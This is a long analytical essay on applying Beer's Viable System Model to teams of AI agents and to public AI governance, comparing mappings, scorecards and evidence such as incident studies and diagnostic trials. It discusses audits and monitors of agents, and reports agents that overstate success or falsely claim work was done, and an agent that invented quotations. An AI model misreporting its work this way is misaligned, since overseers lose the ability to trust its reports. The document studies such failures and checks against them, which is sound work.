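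RACK, a program that Belshaw's company is developing, turns a team's working habits into instructions for its AI tools. It sorts them into three kinds:

- A required instruction applies to everyone and must come with a written reason.
- A default is a shared convention that anyone may adapt without permission.
- A personal instruction never leaves that person's computer.

The program notifies people immediately if a shared rule overrides one of their own, but it does not show managers who has changed a default.

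CASE takes nearly the opposite approach. Its model deployment logs all activity, including the agents' reasoning and tool calls. The log makes accidents much easier to reconstruct, but it would also reveal a good deal about the people who give the agents work. RACK avoids this, but it leaves managers unaware of some of the choices people make. If the default is to check every summary against the case file and a caseworker drops that step, the program will not report it to any manager. A manager could still find the resulting errors by comparing a few summaries with their files. System 3* needs access to the work, but not necessarily a record of every setting each person chose.

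### From the individual to the planet

Governments have to oversee organisations they do not own, as well as the AI they use themselves. Pérez Ríos's *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies* divides this problem into seven levels: the individual, the local community, the region, the country, Europe, the world and the planet. Each level has its own dangers. A person who relies on AI for every decision may lose skills and judgement. A town may let an algorithm make decisions that residents used to make. Countries may compete for dominance in AI, and AI's energy use may worsen climate change.

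Pérez Ríos then lists 26 organisational "pathologies" and gives an AI example for 21 of them. Most of the 26 were developed in 2008 for organisations in general. Some concern the levels themselves. For example, a country may have national and local bodies for AI but nothing in between, so regional problems fall to a body that is too distant or too small, or to nobody.

Others are failures of a particular function. System 3* is missing if no independent party checks how AI affects vulnerable groups. An AI ethics board becomes an "autopoietic beast" if it puts its own growth ahead of getting its policies applied. A country without public channels for reporting discrimination by AI lacks an algedonic channel.

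One of the five pathologies without an AI example is the dominance of System 1, in which operating units are too powerful for the metasystem to restrain. An obvious example seems to be large AI companies (the units) that a government (the metasystem) cannot restrain. Pérez Ríos mentions elsewhere that AI may concentrate power in a few leaders or corporations.

The paper prescribes a method of diagnosis more than any particular reform. An analyst first settles the organisation's identity, purpose and boundaries, then divides its surroundings into levels, examines the functions at each level, and checks that the levels fit together. A table with levels as rows and important factors as columns shows the whole structure. Pérez Ríos leaves a detailed review of remedies outside the paper's scope, but makes general recommendations for ethical frameworks, transparency, public education and regulation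 such as the AI Act.

The higher levels are also harder to diagnose. Pérez Ríos writes that the world has no proper organisation with clear rules and shared values. By Beer's standard, that could mean System 5 is missing. But *Pathways to AGI* stresses that Beer's functions may exist informally and imperfectly, so another analyst could count treaties, summits and UN resolutions as a weak System 5. The model has no threshold for how weak a function can be before it counts as absent.

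### Who would hold the functions, and with what power?

The VSM gives no reason to prefer one legal form to another for the functions it requires, and Pérez Ríos does not assign them to particular offices. For example, a government with no proper audit of AI's effects on vulnerable groups could set up an inspectorate, give the job to its data protection authority, or grant university researchers access to companies' records. Any of these might serve as System 3*, the model's audit function, though they differ in whether they can enter a building, demand documents and publish what they find.

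EU law leaves room for the unannounced checks that Beer had in mind, although it never mentions him. The amended AI Act gives the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, direct authority over certain operators. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. They may also order an operator to give them access to an AI system and explain it. The Office has to notify the national authority before an inspection, but it doesn't have to tell the provider the purpose until the inspection takes place.

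The AI Office also has powers that look more like System 3's. It can make a company's promises legally binding, order the company to comply within a set period and impose fines. To force a company to cooperate, it can charge a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

A company can challenge these decisions in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. None of Beer's five functions is an independent court. In the bakery, a crew that thinks the manager is being unfair can complain to the owners, who are System 5. In the EU, the closest match for System 5 is probably the Parliament and the Council, which adopt the law and should not judge individual cases under it. A government that designed its oversight of AI from the VSM alone could therefore give an inspector strong powers and overlook the need for appeals.

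An authority also needs the skill to exercise its legal powers. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), which does not use the VSM, describes six things that public institutions must be able to do with digital systems, including using them and inspecting them independently. It observes that methods for auditing AI already exist but governing institutions do not apply them, and that agents are hard to audit against criteria fixed in advance. It also argues that a public body loses control of a system before switching it on if, when buying it, the body cannot write down what it needs in order to govern the system or cannot check the supplier's claims.

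Pérez Ríos's paper seems to be the only scholarly work that applies the VSM to public governance of AI in any detail. The university plan is the next closest, but it concerns how institutions use AI internally. Nobody appears to have published a VSM design for a national AI regulator that names the office responsible for each function, its legal powers and the people who could overrule it.

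## Do the proposals agree on what the five systems are, and do they need them?

Assigning Beer's functions to offices or programs helps only if people agree on what counts as performing each one. Designers of AI agents broadly agree that System 1 does the work and System 5 holds the purpose. They disagree about much of what Systems 2 through 4 do, and several leave out System 3*, the audit function.

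The table below compares six mappings, two of them from essays. One, *The Incomplete Agent* on Substack, criticises commercial AI products for lacking most of Beer's functions. The other, *the viable system model and multi scale agency*, explains Hallgren's mathematical definitions informally, using an ordinary company as its example.

| Proposal | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 3* | System 4 | System 5 |
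|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViableOS | Working agents | Shared rules and a coordinator agent | Agent that allocates resources | Auditor on another company's model | Agent that watches the market | Agent that guards values and prepares decisions for a human |
| Kellogg (Strix and Lumen) | Inference and tool calls | Git, a lock, a work queue, step-by-step reasoning | Spending caps, planning, daily priorities | None | Scans of news, inboxes and databases | Persona, values, a check on behaviour |
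| vsm | Tools | Turn-taking in conversations | Rules on safety and spending | None, only an optional event log | Planning by the language model | Purpose and fixed rules |
| *The Incomplete Agent* | Agents that fetch data, analyse and write | Reports of disagreement between models | Orchestrator that keeps agents consistent | Comparison of output with real data | Watch for changes between prompts | Goals and constraints |
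| Kant (Factorio) | Furnaces and assembly machines | Conveyor belts | Balance of supplies | None | Plans for research and new outposts | Mission |
| *the viable system model and multi scale agency* | Teams | Shared calendars and project software | Division heads | None | Strategy and research | Board and mission |

The Ruby library vsm names its parts instead of numbering them, so its Governance part appears under System 3 by elimination. CASE has no row because it does not use the five systems.

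### One component, several systems

Suppose Lumen, Kellogg's coding agent, finds a broken test while writing a new feature and reasons that it should fix the test first. Kellogg lists a model's inference under System 1, its step-by-step reasoning under System 2 and planning under System 3, so this thought fits all three. Under the documentation for the vsm library, the thought would belong to Intelligence, the usual name for System 4, because that part decides what to do next. But *the system inside the system*, Werner's essay about the same library, describes Intelligence as understanding the agent's environment, which is closer to Beer's definition.

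Lumen may then put the feature in its work queue. Kellogg counts the queue mainly as System 2, but adds that it could also be System 3 because Lumen uses it to allocate its own effort.

The proposals also disagree about which system should handle contradictions between agents. ViableOS assigns them to System 2, along with conflicts over deadlines and resources. *The Incomplete Agent* divides them between Systems 2 and 3. If one model puts the chance of a recession at 35% and another at 60%, System 2 reports the difference without choosing between them. If a research agent predicts that the market will fall while a portfolio agent keeps buying, System 3 should detect the conflict. Beer limited System 2 to damping oscillation, which does not cover two forecasts that simply differ.

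Memory is harder to place because it is not one of Beer's five functions. Kellogg splits it between System 2 (the Git history) and System 5 (the memory blocks). *The Incomplete Agent* credits Devin, a commercial coding agent, with part of System 4 because it keeps context between sessions.

The proposals also place quality checks in different systems. Kellogg assigns the subagent that looks for bad behaviour in Strix's messages to System 5, though it inspects the work directly, as an audit does. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* puts AI that scores research articles in System 3, but the AI reads the articles themselves rather than a department's report on them, and Beer assigned this kind of direct inspection to System 3*.

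A component can properly serve several functions, as the bakery's owner does. Mappings become a problem when they are used to decide whether a function is missing. Whether an agent with a queue and no spending limit has a System 3 depends on whether the queue counts as one. A better test is to consider what would happen in a particular event. The queue would help if two projects competed for Lumen's attention, but it would not stop Lumen from spending a month's allowance in a day.

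Some of the disagreement arises because the proposals describe different levels of an organisation. In the informal essay, division heads are System 3 for the teams below them but act as System 1 for a boss who deals only with them. A mapping should therefore state which organisation it describes. That would not resolve Kellogg's three different placements of reasoning, since all three belong to the same agent.

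### The audit that most mappings leave out

Four of the six mappings have no System 3*. The vsm library comes close because it defines an "audit" message type, but the developer has to supply an auditor to send one.

*The Incomplete Agent* calls the audit "the one nobody has" and proposes a version for economic forecasting. It turns a language model's opinion into a number and feeds this into a Kalman filter, a method that combines uncertain measurements and gives noisier ones less weight. A real economic indicator might have a noise value of 0.5, while the model's opinion gets at least 5.0. If these values are variances, as is usual, the indicator counts ten times as much. Suppose the indicator implies a 30% chance of recession and the model says 60%. With no other information, the combined estimate is 32.7%:

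(10 × 30 + 1 × 60) ÷ 11 = 32.7

This limits the harm from a bad opinion, but the opinion still moves the estimate. Nobody has to find out why the model was wrong, whereas Beer's audit would examine the analysis itself.

In the essay's design, opinions also lose influence as they age. Breaking news has a half-life of six hours, so after a day it has a sixteenth of its original influence. The essay assigns this mechanism to System 4, although the mechanism controls how much weight the system gives to its own earlier output.

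### Enderle's scorecard

In March 2026, Enderle compared ViableOS with four libraries for building agents by scoring them on Beer's functions. Enderle did the scoring alone and gave no criteria.

| Software | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 3* | System 4 | System 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| LangGraph | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
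| OpenAI Agents | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| AutoGen | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| ViableOS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The article applies its criteria inconsistently. In the text, every framework has operations and AutoGen is among those where "this part works", but the table gives AutoGen only half a mark for operations. ViableOS gets full marks despite having no runtime engine. Its "yes" for audit means that it can generate a configuration that includes an auditor, while LangGraph gets "no" because developers have to build the auditor themselves. ViableOS can export its configurations to LangGraph, so a team whose ViableOS configuration scores six out of six could run on software that scores one and a half.

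AutoGen may have received its half mark for coordination because of its conversation loop. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoGen as one of several systems that fix this loop in advance, which can keep agents from interfering with each other's work. LangGraph gets no mark for coordination, though it also lets a developer fix which step may follow which.

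Enderle emphasizes the channels between agents, but the scorecard covers only the functions. It has no column for the alarm channel or for whether an order from System 3 reaches the agent that should carry it out.

The frameworks may have gained features since March. Checking whether the scores still hold would mean searching each framework's current documentation for specific mechanisms, such as spending caps, independent checks and scheduled scans. Anyone doing this would first have to decide whether a feature counts if the developer has to write part of it.

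### Organisation theory without Beer

Other researchers take their ideas from mainstream organisation science. An INSEAD working paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, argues that a century of this research has identified problems that every group with a goal must solve, whether its members are people or programs. It reports that the failures in an existing catalogue, drawn from 1,642 records of agent teams at work, sort "almost perfectly" into these problems. It leaves open which solutions would suit AI agents.

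The result suggests that a developer could diagnose a failing team without the VSM. But fitting failures neatly into a framework's categories is weak evidence for that framework. *The Incomplete Agent* lists seven faults of AI products, including lack of memory and reliance on one model, and finds that they map "perfectly" onto gaps in Beer's functions. If both frameworks have a place for every failure, sorting failures cannot show which is better. It would be more useful to look for failures that only one framework had led developers to expect.

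A survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), describes Pan and colleagues' catalogue of failures, which has three groups: faults in specification and system design, agents at odds with one another, and failures to check work or stop properly. Systems 2 and 3* would cover much of the last two groups. No group specifically covers failure to notice changes in the outside world. Records of single tasks may be too short to show what happens to a team without a System 4.

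The survey also describes AgentAsk, which classifies errors in passing information from one agent to another as data gaps, drifting references, corrupted signals or capability gaps. These categories are more useful to a programmer than a finding that System 2 is weak.

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, cover the design, growth and management of agent teams. They also define when an organising principle is worth having:

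E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

S is the team of agents, R is a measure of its performance, H is the new principle and H₀ is the one it replaces. The averages cover a chosen set of tasks. If adding an auditor raises a team's average score from 76 to 80, the auditor passes the test. None of the VSM designs includes a comparable standard. An alarm that matters only once a year could fail this test unless the tasks include a rare disaster and the score gives that disaster enough weight.

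Xian and colleagues take five principles from organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. One is awareness of what is happening on the front line, which resembles Beer's audit. Another is deference to expertise, where knowledge counts for more than rank in a crisis. This would let the pastry cook who mixed the batter decide which cakes to throw away. Beer's alarm instead takes the crisis to the bakery's owner, but the bakery could sensibly use both.

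Xian and colleagues also ask who answers for a failure when agents use tools from several companies. An agent that selects and operates all its tools answers for everything it does. If each supplier provides an agent to run its own tools, the supplier answers for those tools, and the user's agent answers for choosing the supplier. Beer's accountability channel connects units to the management of one organisation, so it does not settle which firm answers for a failure.

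They warn that an agent team cannot simply copy a human organisation, partly because language models do not consistently stay in their assigned roles over long exchanges. The warning also applies to teams built from Beer's model.

### Does a label change what an agent does?

Chen and colleagues built a framework called IMACS that separates three choices: who is on the team, how the members coordinate, and which procedure combines their work, such as voting or debate. A developer can change one without rewriting the others. The roles come from the management researcher Meredith Belbin, and the coordination methods from Henry Mintzberg. At most one agent can be labeled "accountable".

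In one experiment, Chen and colleagues moved this label from the team's chair to its critic, or removed it, and kept the rest of the team the same. Voting and debate ignore the label, and each procedure's average score on school mathematics problems varied by no more than 0.04. In another procedure, the accountable agent writes the final answer, so moving the label to the critic changed which language model wrote it. This change raised the average score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, from 0.34 to 0.42.

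Naming an agent after one of Beer's systems, for example by calling it "auditor", may change its prompt, but the name doesn't give the agent power to inspect or stop anything unless the software treats an auditor differently.

IMACS provides weaker evidence that one team structure is better than another. Using the same procedure, three team structures, including one based on the ministries of Tang-dynasty China, differed by up to 0.20 in their scores on the mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues take this as direct evidence that organisation matters. But each score is based on ten questions, and the scores of functionally identical teams differed by about 0.17 in single runs. In the main comparison, no procedure beat the best single model by more than 0.01.

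*Governance by Design* (2026) plans institutions for societies of agents around four functions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Its structure is recursive, like that of Beer's model. Each function contains the same four again, which gives sixteen cells. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) divides a single agent into four core subsystems and an optional fifth for communicating with other agents. These different counts don't refute Beer's model, since he admitted that the number five was arbitrary, but they make it harder to argue that his particular five systems are necessary.

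### A thousand agents and one lead

Anthropic organised one of its largest agent teams with much less theory. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic gave them no structure beyond a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. The lead divided up the work, and the helpers asked the lead when a task was unclear.

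The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one machine had exhausted the machine's memory, disk space or processing power. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, a grader checked the submitted proofs, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

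An observer who knows the VSM could call the helpers System 1, the database System 2, the lead System 3, and the grader and monitor System 3*. The grader is a counterexample to the claim that nobody has an audit, since it checked the proofs themselves instead of relying on the agents' reports. System 4 has no obvious match. The agents had a fixed list of 60 statements to prove and no internet access, so they had no outside environment to monitor. Anthropic's staff had set the purpose beforehand.

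This does not refute Beer, because his model concerns organisations that must survive in a changing environment, while the team only had to finish a proof. But many companies want agents for this kind of work, and a team can evidently do it without all five functions.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but struggle when they deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Beer's operating units are more like these peers than like tools, so the VSM has more to offer groups of such peers than it does a team of temporary helpers.

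### The case for using it as a diagnosis

Defenders of the VSM can accept proposals that describe the five systems differently. *Pathways to AGI* presents the model as a diagnostic tool for finding which functions a system needs to survive. According to O'Reilly's *The Viable Systems Model*, Beer called it an "insight machine". Belshaw's study notes, *TB871*, report a related argument from the systems practitioner Patrick Hoverstadt that how well people can manage an organisation depends on how good their model of it is.

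Used this way, the VSM covers some questions that the alternatives leave out. IMACS assembles a team for a task and has no function that monitors the outside world between tasks. Its tests also exclude human approval and failures caused by changing outside conditions. Xian and colleagues discuss adapting to change, but in their comparison with firms, the user or provider sets the agents' goals. The team itself therefore has no equivalent of System 5 to weigh present work against future needs.

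The audit is less distinctive. *Artificial organisations*, a study from the University of Southampton, uses one agent to draft a document and another to check its facts. It bases this arrangement on human institutions in general. Anthropic's team also had independent checks.

Kellogg's rule for diagnosis is that if nobody can identify a process that would do a job, the job is not being done. That rule can miss informal functions, which *Pathways to AGI* would count. Suppose a small firm has no auditor, but its founder often opens the agents' files out of curiosity. The founder's habit counts under Kellogg's rule only if someone thinks to mention it. Asking when and how somebody last caught a false report would be more likely to reveal the habit.

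The search also depends on which version of the model people use. Kellogg's list has five entries and no System 3*, so nothing in it prompts the reader to ask who independently inspects the agents' finished work.

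## Has any of these proposals been tested?

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI agents work better when they have the functions in Beer's model. The existing tests instead check whether a program writes the right files, count what goes wrong with agents in general, or assess whether a language model can grade research papers and diagnose an organisation. The main test of the Viable System Model itself is a survey of managers.

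### Software tests and builders' reports

ViableOS has 245 automated tests, which check the software that writes the configuration but not the agents that are supposed to follow it. Its roadmap lists "benchmark integration" for version 0.4, one version after the runtime engine, which has not yet been released.

In March 2026, Enderle announced a more direct test of ViableOS, at the healthcare software firm where the original trouble had occurred. Enderle promised to document the whole process publicly, and wrote that it would be just as informative if the generated settings failed to change the agents' behaviour. As of 23 June 2026, Enderle's article feed had no report of the trial. Even a good result would be hard to interpret, because a founder who redesigns a team of agents also watches it more closely.

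Kellogg's account of Strix and Lumen is based on watching the two agents for a few weeks. The claim that values made Lumen autonomous is an impression, though Git histories and logs would let Kellogg count, for example, how often Lumen stalled before and after it received its values. Kellogg also mentions having to log in by hand every week to keep Strix running, so in January 2026 Strix could run for at most about a week without human help.

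Hilbert's project counted its agent's lapses into the "helpful-agent attractor", but it did the counting itself and had no second agent for comparison. If the rate fell, the agent could be lapsing less often, or the checks could be missing more of the lapses.

The best practical evidence for any single function is a comment under Enderle's first article. Signalstack, the reader who runs a similar team, had found that agents "consistently overstate success". An agent would report a clean deployment after three retries, or an email sent when delivery had silently failed. Signalstack added a short check after each cycle, using ordinary code to see whether the file changed or the outside service accepted the request. Signalstack ranks this among the most worthwhile changes, but gives no figures. The check is a simple form of System 3*, though signalstack built it without Beer's model in mind.

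### CASE's three studies

Telukunta and colleagues collected far more evidence than anyone else, all from public sources. They stated their predictions before coding the material and reported the ones that failed.

Their first study covers 62 incidents in which an AI agent caused harm or was exploited. They took 35 from the AI Incident Database, 26 from companies' own accounts and researchers' disclosures, and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository. An incident qualified only if the system planned and used tools over several steps and the account explained how the failure happened. They excluded robots, self-driving cars and laboratory benchmarks. Of the 62 incidents, 37 are from 2025 and 11 are from the first seven months of 2026.

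The primary layer of each incident is the first of CASE's four layers that could have stopped it. Any other layer that contributed is secondary.

| Layer | Primary layer | Involved at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single agent | 52 | 53 |
| 2. Interacting agents | 7 | 17 |
| 3. Human oversight | 2 | 43 |
| 4. Running the fleet | 1 | 49 |

Of the 62 incidents, 51 (82%) involved more than one layer. Telukunta and colleagues had expected many incidents to start in Layers 2 and 3, but only nine did. They attribute this to their own rule, because Layer 1 comes first and a well-built agent could have stopped most of the incidents.

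Two language models coded 363 candidate incidents. Claude Opus 4.8 read each one twice, with differently worded instructions, and fixed rules converted its answers into layers. GPT-5.6 then repeated the task independently. Telukunta, the only human coder, settled every disagreement.

Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.83 between the two Claude readings. It was 0.64 between Claude and GPT-5.6, although they agreed on 331 of the 363 cases, because both models rejected most candidates and would have agreed about three-quarters of the time by chance. Most of their disagreements were about whether a system counted as an agent. Settling the disagreements raised the number of incidents from 50 to 62.

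These figures concern the primary layers, but the headline 82% depends on the secondary layers, on which the two models agreed least. Telukunta and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.17 between the models' lists of secondary layers. Overlap is the number of layers that both models listed, divided by the number that at least one listed. If one model lists Layers 3 and 4 and the other lists only Layer 4, the overlap is 0.5.

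The definitions also raise the figure. Layer 4 includes missing monitoring, and an incident serious enough to reach a public database has usually got past any monitoring in place. When investigators study an accident, with or without AI, they usually find several points at which somebody could have stopped it.

For the second study, Telukunta and colleagues read the public documentation of 22 tools that companies can buy for running agents: six that filter or route an agent's requests, nine that monitor and evaluate agents, and seven that coordinate them or bring in a human. They rated a tool "full" for a layer if its documentation described at least one of the relevant controls in working detail, and "partial" if it claimed one with little detail.

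| Layer | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single agent | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 2. Interacting agents | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| 3. Human oversight | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 4. Running the fleet | 9 | 11 | 2 |

None of the tools Telukunta and colleagues assessed fully covered how agents affect one another as a group, for example by tracking how one agent's error spreads. This result depends on what the tools' documentation mentions, and the paper reports no second coder or agreement figure for it. It also depends on the choice of categories. CrewAI, LangGraph, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK all got full marks for human oversight in this assessment, but in Enderle's scorecard none of the four had more than one and a half of Beer's six functions.

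For the third study, Telukunta and colleagues worked out CASE's maturity score for 35 companies' use of agents, based on case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. All 35 fell in the lowest band, below 0.25. In fact, 28 of them had identical marks: 0.25 for Layers 1, 3 and 4, and zero for Layer 2. That gives

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075

The zero for Layer 2 almost determines the result, because a company that scores zero there needs an average of 0.83 on the other three layers to leave the lowest band. A score of 0.25 for Layer 2 requires public evidence of two specialised controls, such as a register of which agents affect which others, and companies have little reason to describe these controls in a case study. The sample also includes systems that use tools but may have only one agent. A system with only one agent would get zero for Layer 2 because it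 has no other agents to govern.

Telukunta and colleagues call their scoring conservative because they treat a lack of evidence as a lack of capability. But they had predicted low scores, so this rule favoured their prediction. They acknowledge that the scores are lower bounds.

All three studies describe a problem, but none tests CASE as the remedy. The first includes only failures, so it cannot show whether agents that ran safely had better controls. In the third, no company scored well enough to be compared with the rest. A test would score many companies, then count their failures per thousand decisions over the following year. The only evidence on whether the controls work comes from platforms that Telukunta and colleagues have run themselves. They found that emergency overrides and rollbacks stayed useful only when people practised using them, but they give no numbers. Beer's ideas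 also supply only part of one layer of CASE, so even a successful trial might not show how much the VSM contributed.

### Grading research papers

*Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* includes an experiment with AI, though not one that tests the VSM. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national exercise in which panels of academics grade published research from one to four stars. The government funds universities only for work graded three or four stars, so universities spend a great deal of time grading their own papers to decide which to submit.

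The researchers had GPT-4.1 mark 822 business and management papers that 11 universities had submitted in 2021. Each mark was out of 100 for rigour, originality and significance. The model marked each paper five times, and the researchers used the average.

The researchers could not compare these marks with the panels' grades for individual papers, because the REF had destroyed those grades and kept only the percentage of each university's papers at each grade. They therefore set grade boundaries for each university to match its percentages. If the panels had given 30% of a university's papers four stars, for example, the researchers set the four-star boundary just below the model's top 30% for that university. Averaged over all 11 universities, the boundaries were about 49, 59 and 69.

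This method would reproduce each university's percentages even if the model's marks were random. Comparing the boundaries across universities is more informative, and they match only roughly. The four-star boundary ranged from 63 at one university to 77 at another, although most papers scored between 50 and 70. A paper marked 70 would get four stars at the first university and three at the second.

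The study includes a small test of consistency. In 18 cases, two universities had submitted the same paper, so the model marked it twice, with no indication that it was a duplicate. Both copies got the same number of stars in 15 cases. In two of the other three, one copy got two stars and the other got three, which is the difference between no funding and some. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* derives a "90% confidence rate" from these pairs, but the test compares the model's scores with each other, not with a human judge's.

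The researchers used the VSM only to interpret the result, placing the grading in System 3, so their numbers don't depend on the VSM. They conclude that AI can take over such work "without producing any degradation in systemic integrity". But no university used the marks to make a decision during the study, so the grading could not have degraded anything.

### Diagnosing invented organisations

*OrgLens* (Belshaw, 2026) reverses the usual arrangement by using an AI agent to diagnose a human organisation with the VSM. The agent, Raven, reads interview notes and describes the organisation in Beer's terms, with quotations as evidence. Ordinary code then searches that description for faults, such as a System 4 that nobody runs.

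Claude wrote two fictional organisations for the first trials. Tidewell Community Energy, a solar co-operative, had 11 planted problems. In one of them, the person in charge of installations never heard about a volunteer's near miss on a ladder. Calder Valley Food Network, a food bank charity, had seven planted problems. Some parts of each organisation were deliberately healthy, to test for false alarms.

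The code found all 18 problems and raised no false alarms. But in this test it was given finished descriptions, which AI had also prepared, so the score shows only that the code worked as intended when the description was correct. A second test exposed three gaps in the code, including that it never checked for a bargain over resources between a unit and the centre.

Describing the organisation is the harder step. Belshaw found that the agent did this better than expected but made some of the same mistakes as people, such as swapping two of Beer's systems or choosing the wrong level of recursion. One of the food bank's hubs runs a parcel service, a café and an advice desk in one building. If an agent lists the café alongside the three hubs, the code will check for coordination between the café and the other hubs, and may never check whether the hub coordinates its own services. The code cannot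 detect this mistake because it takes the description as given.

Later trials used three invented organisations. A second *OrgLens* note (2026) describes how Belshaw had AI models play the reports' readers, including a garden-centre owner who distrusts consultants. Six of these simulated readers gave the first reports two out of five for clarity. Telling the agent to check its own evidence helped little, so Belshaw had Raven add code that compares every quotation with the notes. The code caught quotations that the agent had invented.

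The third *OrgLens* note (2026) contains a controlled comparison, which is rare in this field. Belshaw trained one version of the agent over three rounds of feedback and left another with the original instructions. The trained version met 25 of 27 standards for interviews and reports, and the untrained one met 23. The trained version found 24 of 26 planted problems, and the untrained one found 23. Belshaw considers the difference in problems found too small to mean much, and concludes that training improved the agent's discipline but not its judgement. AI models again played the interviewees and the assessors.

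None of the trials included an agent without the VSM. A language model might find most of the planted problems if simply asked what was wrong with the food bank. The planted problems were also ones that the VSM looks for, so the trials could not show what it misses. Belshaw released the tool to the public on 9 October 2026, in *Introducing OrgLens, a systems-based health check for organisations* (2026), and real organisations can now try it.

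### A survey of managers

Enderle writes that the VSM has been validated on "governments, corporations, and cooperatives". Most of that evidence is case studies by people who wanted to show the model is useful. Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, knew of no published case where applying the model had failed, which suggests that people do not publish their failures.

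For a doctoral thesis, Crisan Tran surveyed start-ups in 2006 and found that those with a stronger System 4 tended to be more viable, though the founders had trouble telling Systems 3, 4 and 5 apart. For another, Frost studied groups of specialists at Siemens in 2005 and found a strong correlation between Beer's functions and how long the groups lasted.

Schwaninger and Scheef collected 349 completed questionnaires at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, and could use 261. Most came from senior managers. Forty questions measured how well developed each function was. For System 4, for example, they asked whether the company watched outside developments and changed its strategy in response.

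Viability was harder to measure, since every company at the congress was still in business. Schwaninger and Scheef used company culture as a substitute. Managers rated their company on scales between opposites, such as open and closed, adaptive and unadaptive, or modest and arrogant. Schwaninger and Scheef assumed that companies nearer the first word in each pair are more likely to last.

The table gives the regression coefficients, which show how the culture score changes with each function when the other four stay the same.

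| Function | All firms | 50 or more staff | Under 50 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.154 | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| System 2 | 0.206 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| Systems 3 and 3* | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.190 |
| System 4 | 0.131 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
| System 5 | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.304 |

Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 had positive and statistically significant effects on culture across the whole sample. Together with the firm's age and size, the functions account for 48.5% of the variation in culture. The size of each effect is less certain, because the coefficients are labelled as standardised but the table includes a constant, which a fully standardised regression would not have.

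The result for System 3 contradicted the prediction. System 3 scores rose with the culture score when considered alone, but the link disappeared once the other functions were included, and in small firms it turned negative. Schwaninger and Scheef suggest that companies now manage their operations through teams and networks that the questions did not capture. That may be true, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. The results also did not support Beer's emphasis on balance, since companies with uneven functions scored no worse on culture than companies with even ones.

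The survey has no separate result for the audit function, System 3*, because answers about it correlated so strongly with answers about System 3 that Schwaninger and Scheef had to merge them. The questions on System 3* covered internal audits, but also sports events, excursions and coffee with the staff.

A bigger weakness is that the same manager answered both halves of the questionnaire. A manager who is proud of the company will tend to score both its planning and its culture highly. Some questions also overlap, since "shared values" counts towards System 2 and a coherent culture counts towards viability. Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledge the problem of relying on a single informant. They also tried three measures of financial performance over the previous three years, which would have been more independent, but the results were inconclusive.

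The paper concludes that its survey strongly supports Beer's claim that the functions are necessary and sufficient for viability. But the survey cannot show that the functions are necessary, because it includes no company that failed. In a slightly larger group of 353 companies, 212 scored 3 out of 5 or lower on every function, and all of them were still operating. Either a company can survive with weak functions, or the survey questions do not measure the functions as Beer meant them.

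*A cybernetic perspective on service provision in medium-sized enterprises* (2025) describes a study that could avoid some of these problems. Its author is leading the reorganisation of her employer's business according to Beer's model and plans to measure the effect on work and processes. The project was still under way in September 2025.

Little of the survey applies to software. A team of agents has no culture of the kind the questionnaire measures, and people in a firm often make up for a missing function without being asked, as when a shop assistant tells a baker about a complaint. Agents may or may not do the same. The survey does give designers one reason for caution, because its results did not support a function that several of them treat as essential, central control of operations together with audit.

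### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published study that keeps the agents, tasks and budget the same while removing Beer's functions one at a time, which engineers call an ablation test. Software suits this kind of test better than firms do, because a researcher can run the same team of agents 300 times, each time with or without an auditor, and nobody can do that with a company.

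The closest existing studies did not test any of these proposals. Chen and colleagues moved a label from one agent to another, Belshaw varied an agent's training, and the INSEAD paper sorted the records of teams that had already failed.

An ablation test would compare a full team with six copies of it, each lacking one function or the alarm channel. System 1 has to stay in every copy because it does the work. The test also needs an event that gives each function something to do. A test with only ordinary coding tasks would probably make System 4 look like a waste of money, because nothing outside the team would change.

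| Removed | Event during the run | What should get worse |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Two agents need the same file | Overwritten and repeated work |
| System 3 | The budget falls by a third | Important tasks run out of money |
| System 3* | An agent reports work it has not done | False reports that nobody catches |
| System 4 | A supplier announces a change to its software | Breakdowns on the day of the change |
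| System 5 | A deadline conflicts with a privacy rule | Different agents make opposite choices |
| Algedonic channel | A customer comes to harm | Time until a human knows |

Beer's model predicts the pattern in the last column, so the test results could contradict it. If the team without System 4 handles the supplier's change as well as the full team, that team did not need a separate System 4. If removing any function causes the same general decline, the functions are less distinct than Beer thought.

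A researcher who removes the auditor from a team must decide what to do with its share of the token budget, which might be 10%. If those tokens go unused, the test shows whether auditing does any good. If the working agents get them instead, the test shows whether auditing is a better use of the tokens than more work by those agents, which is what a company would want to know.

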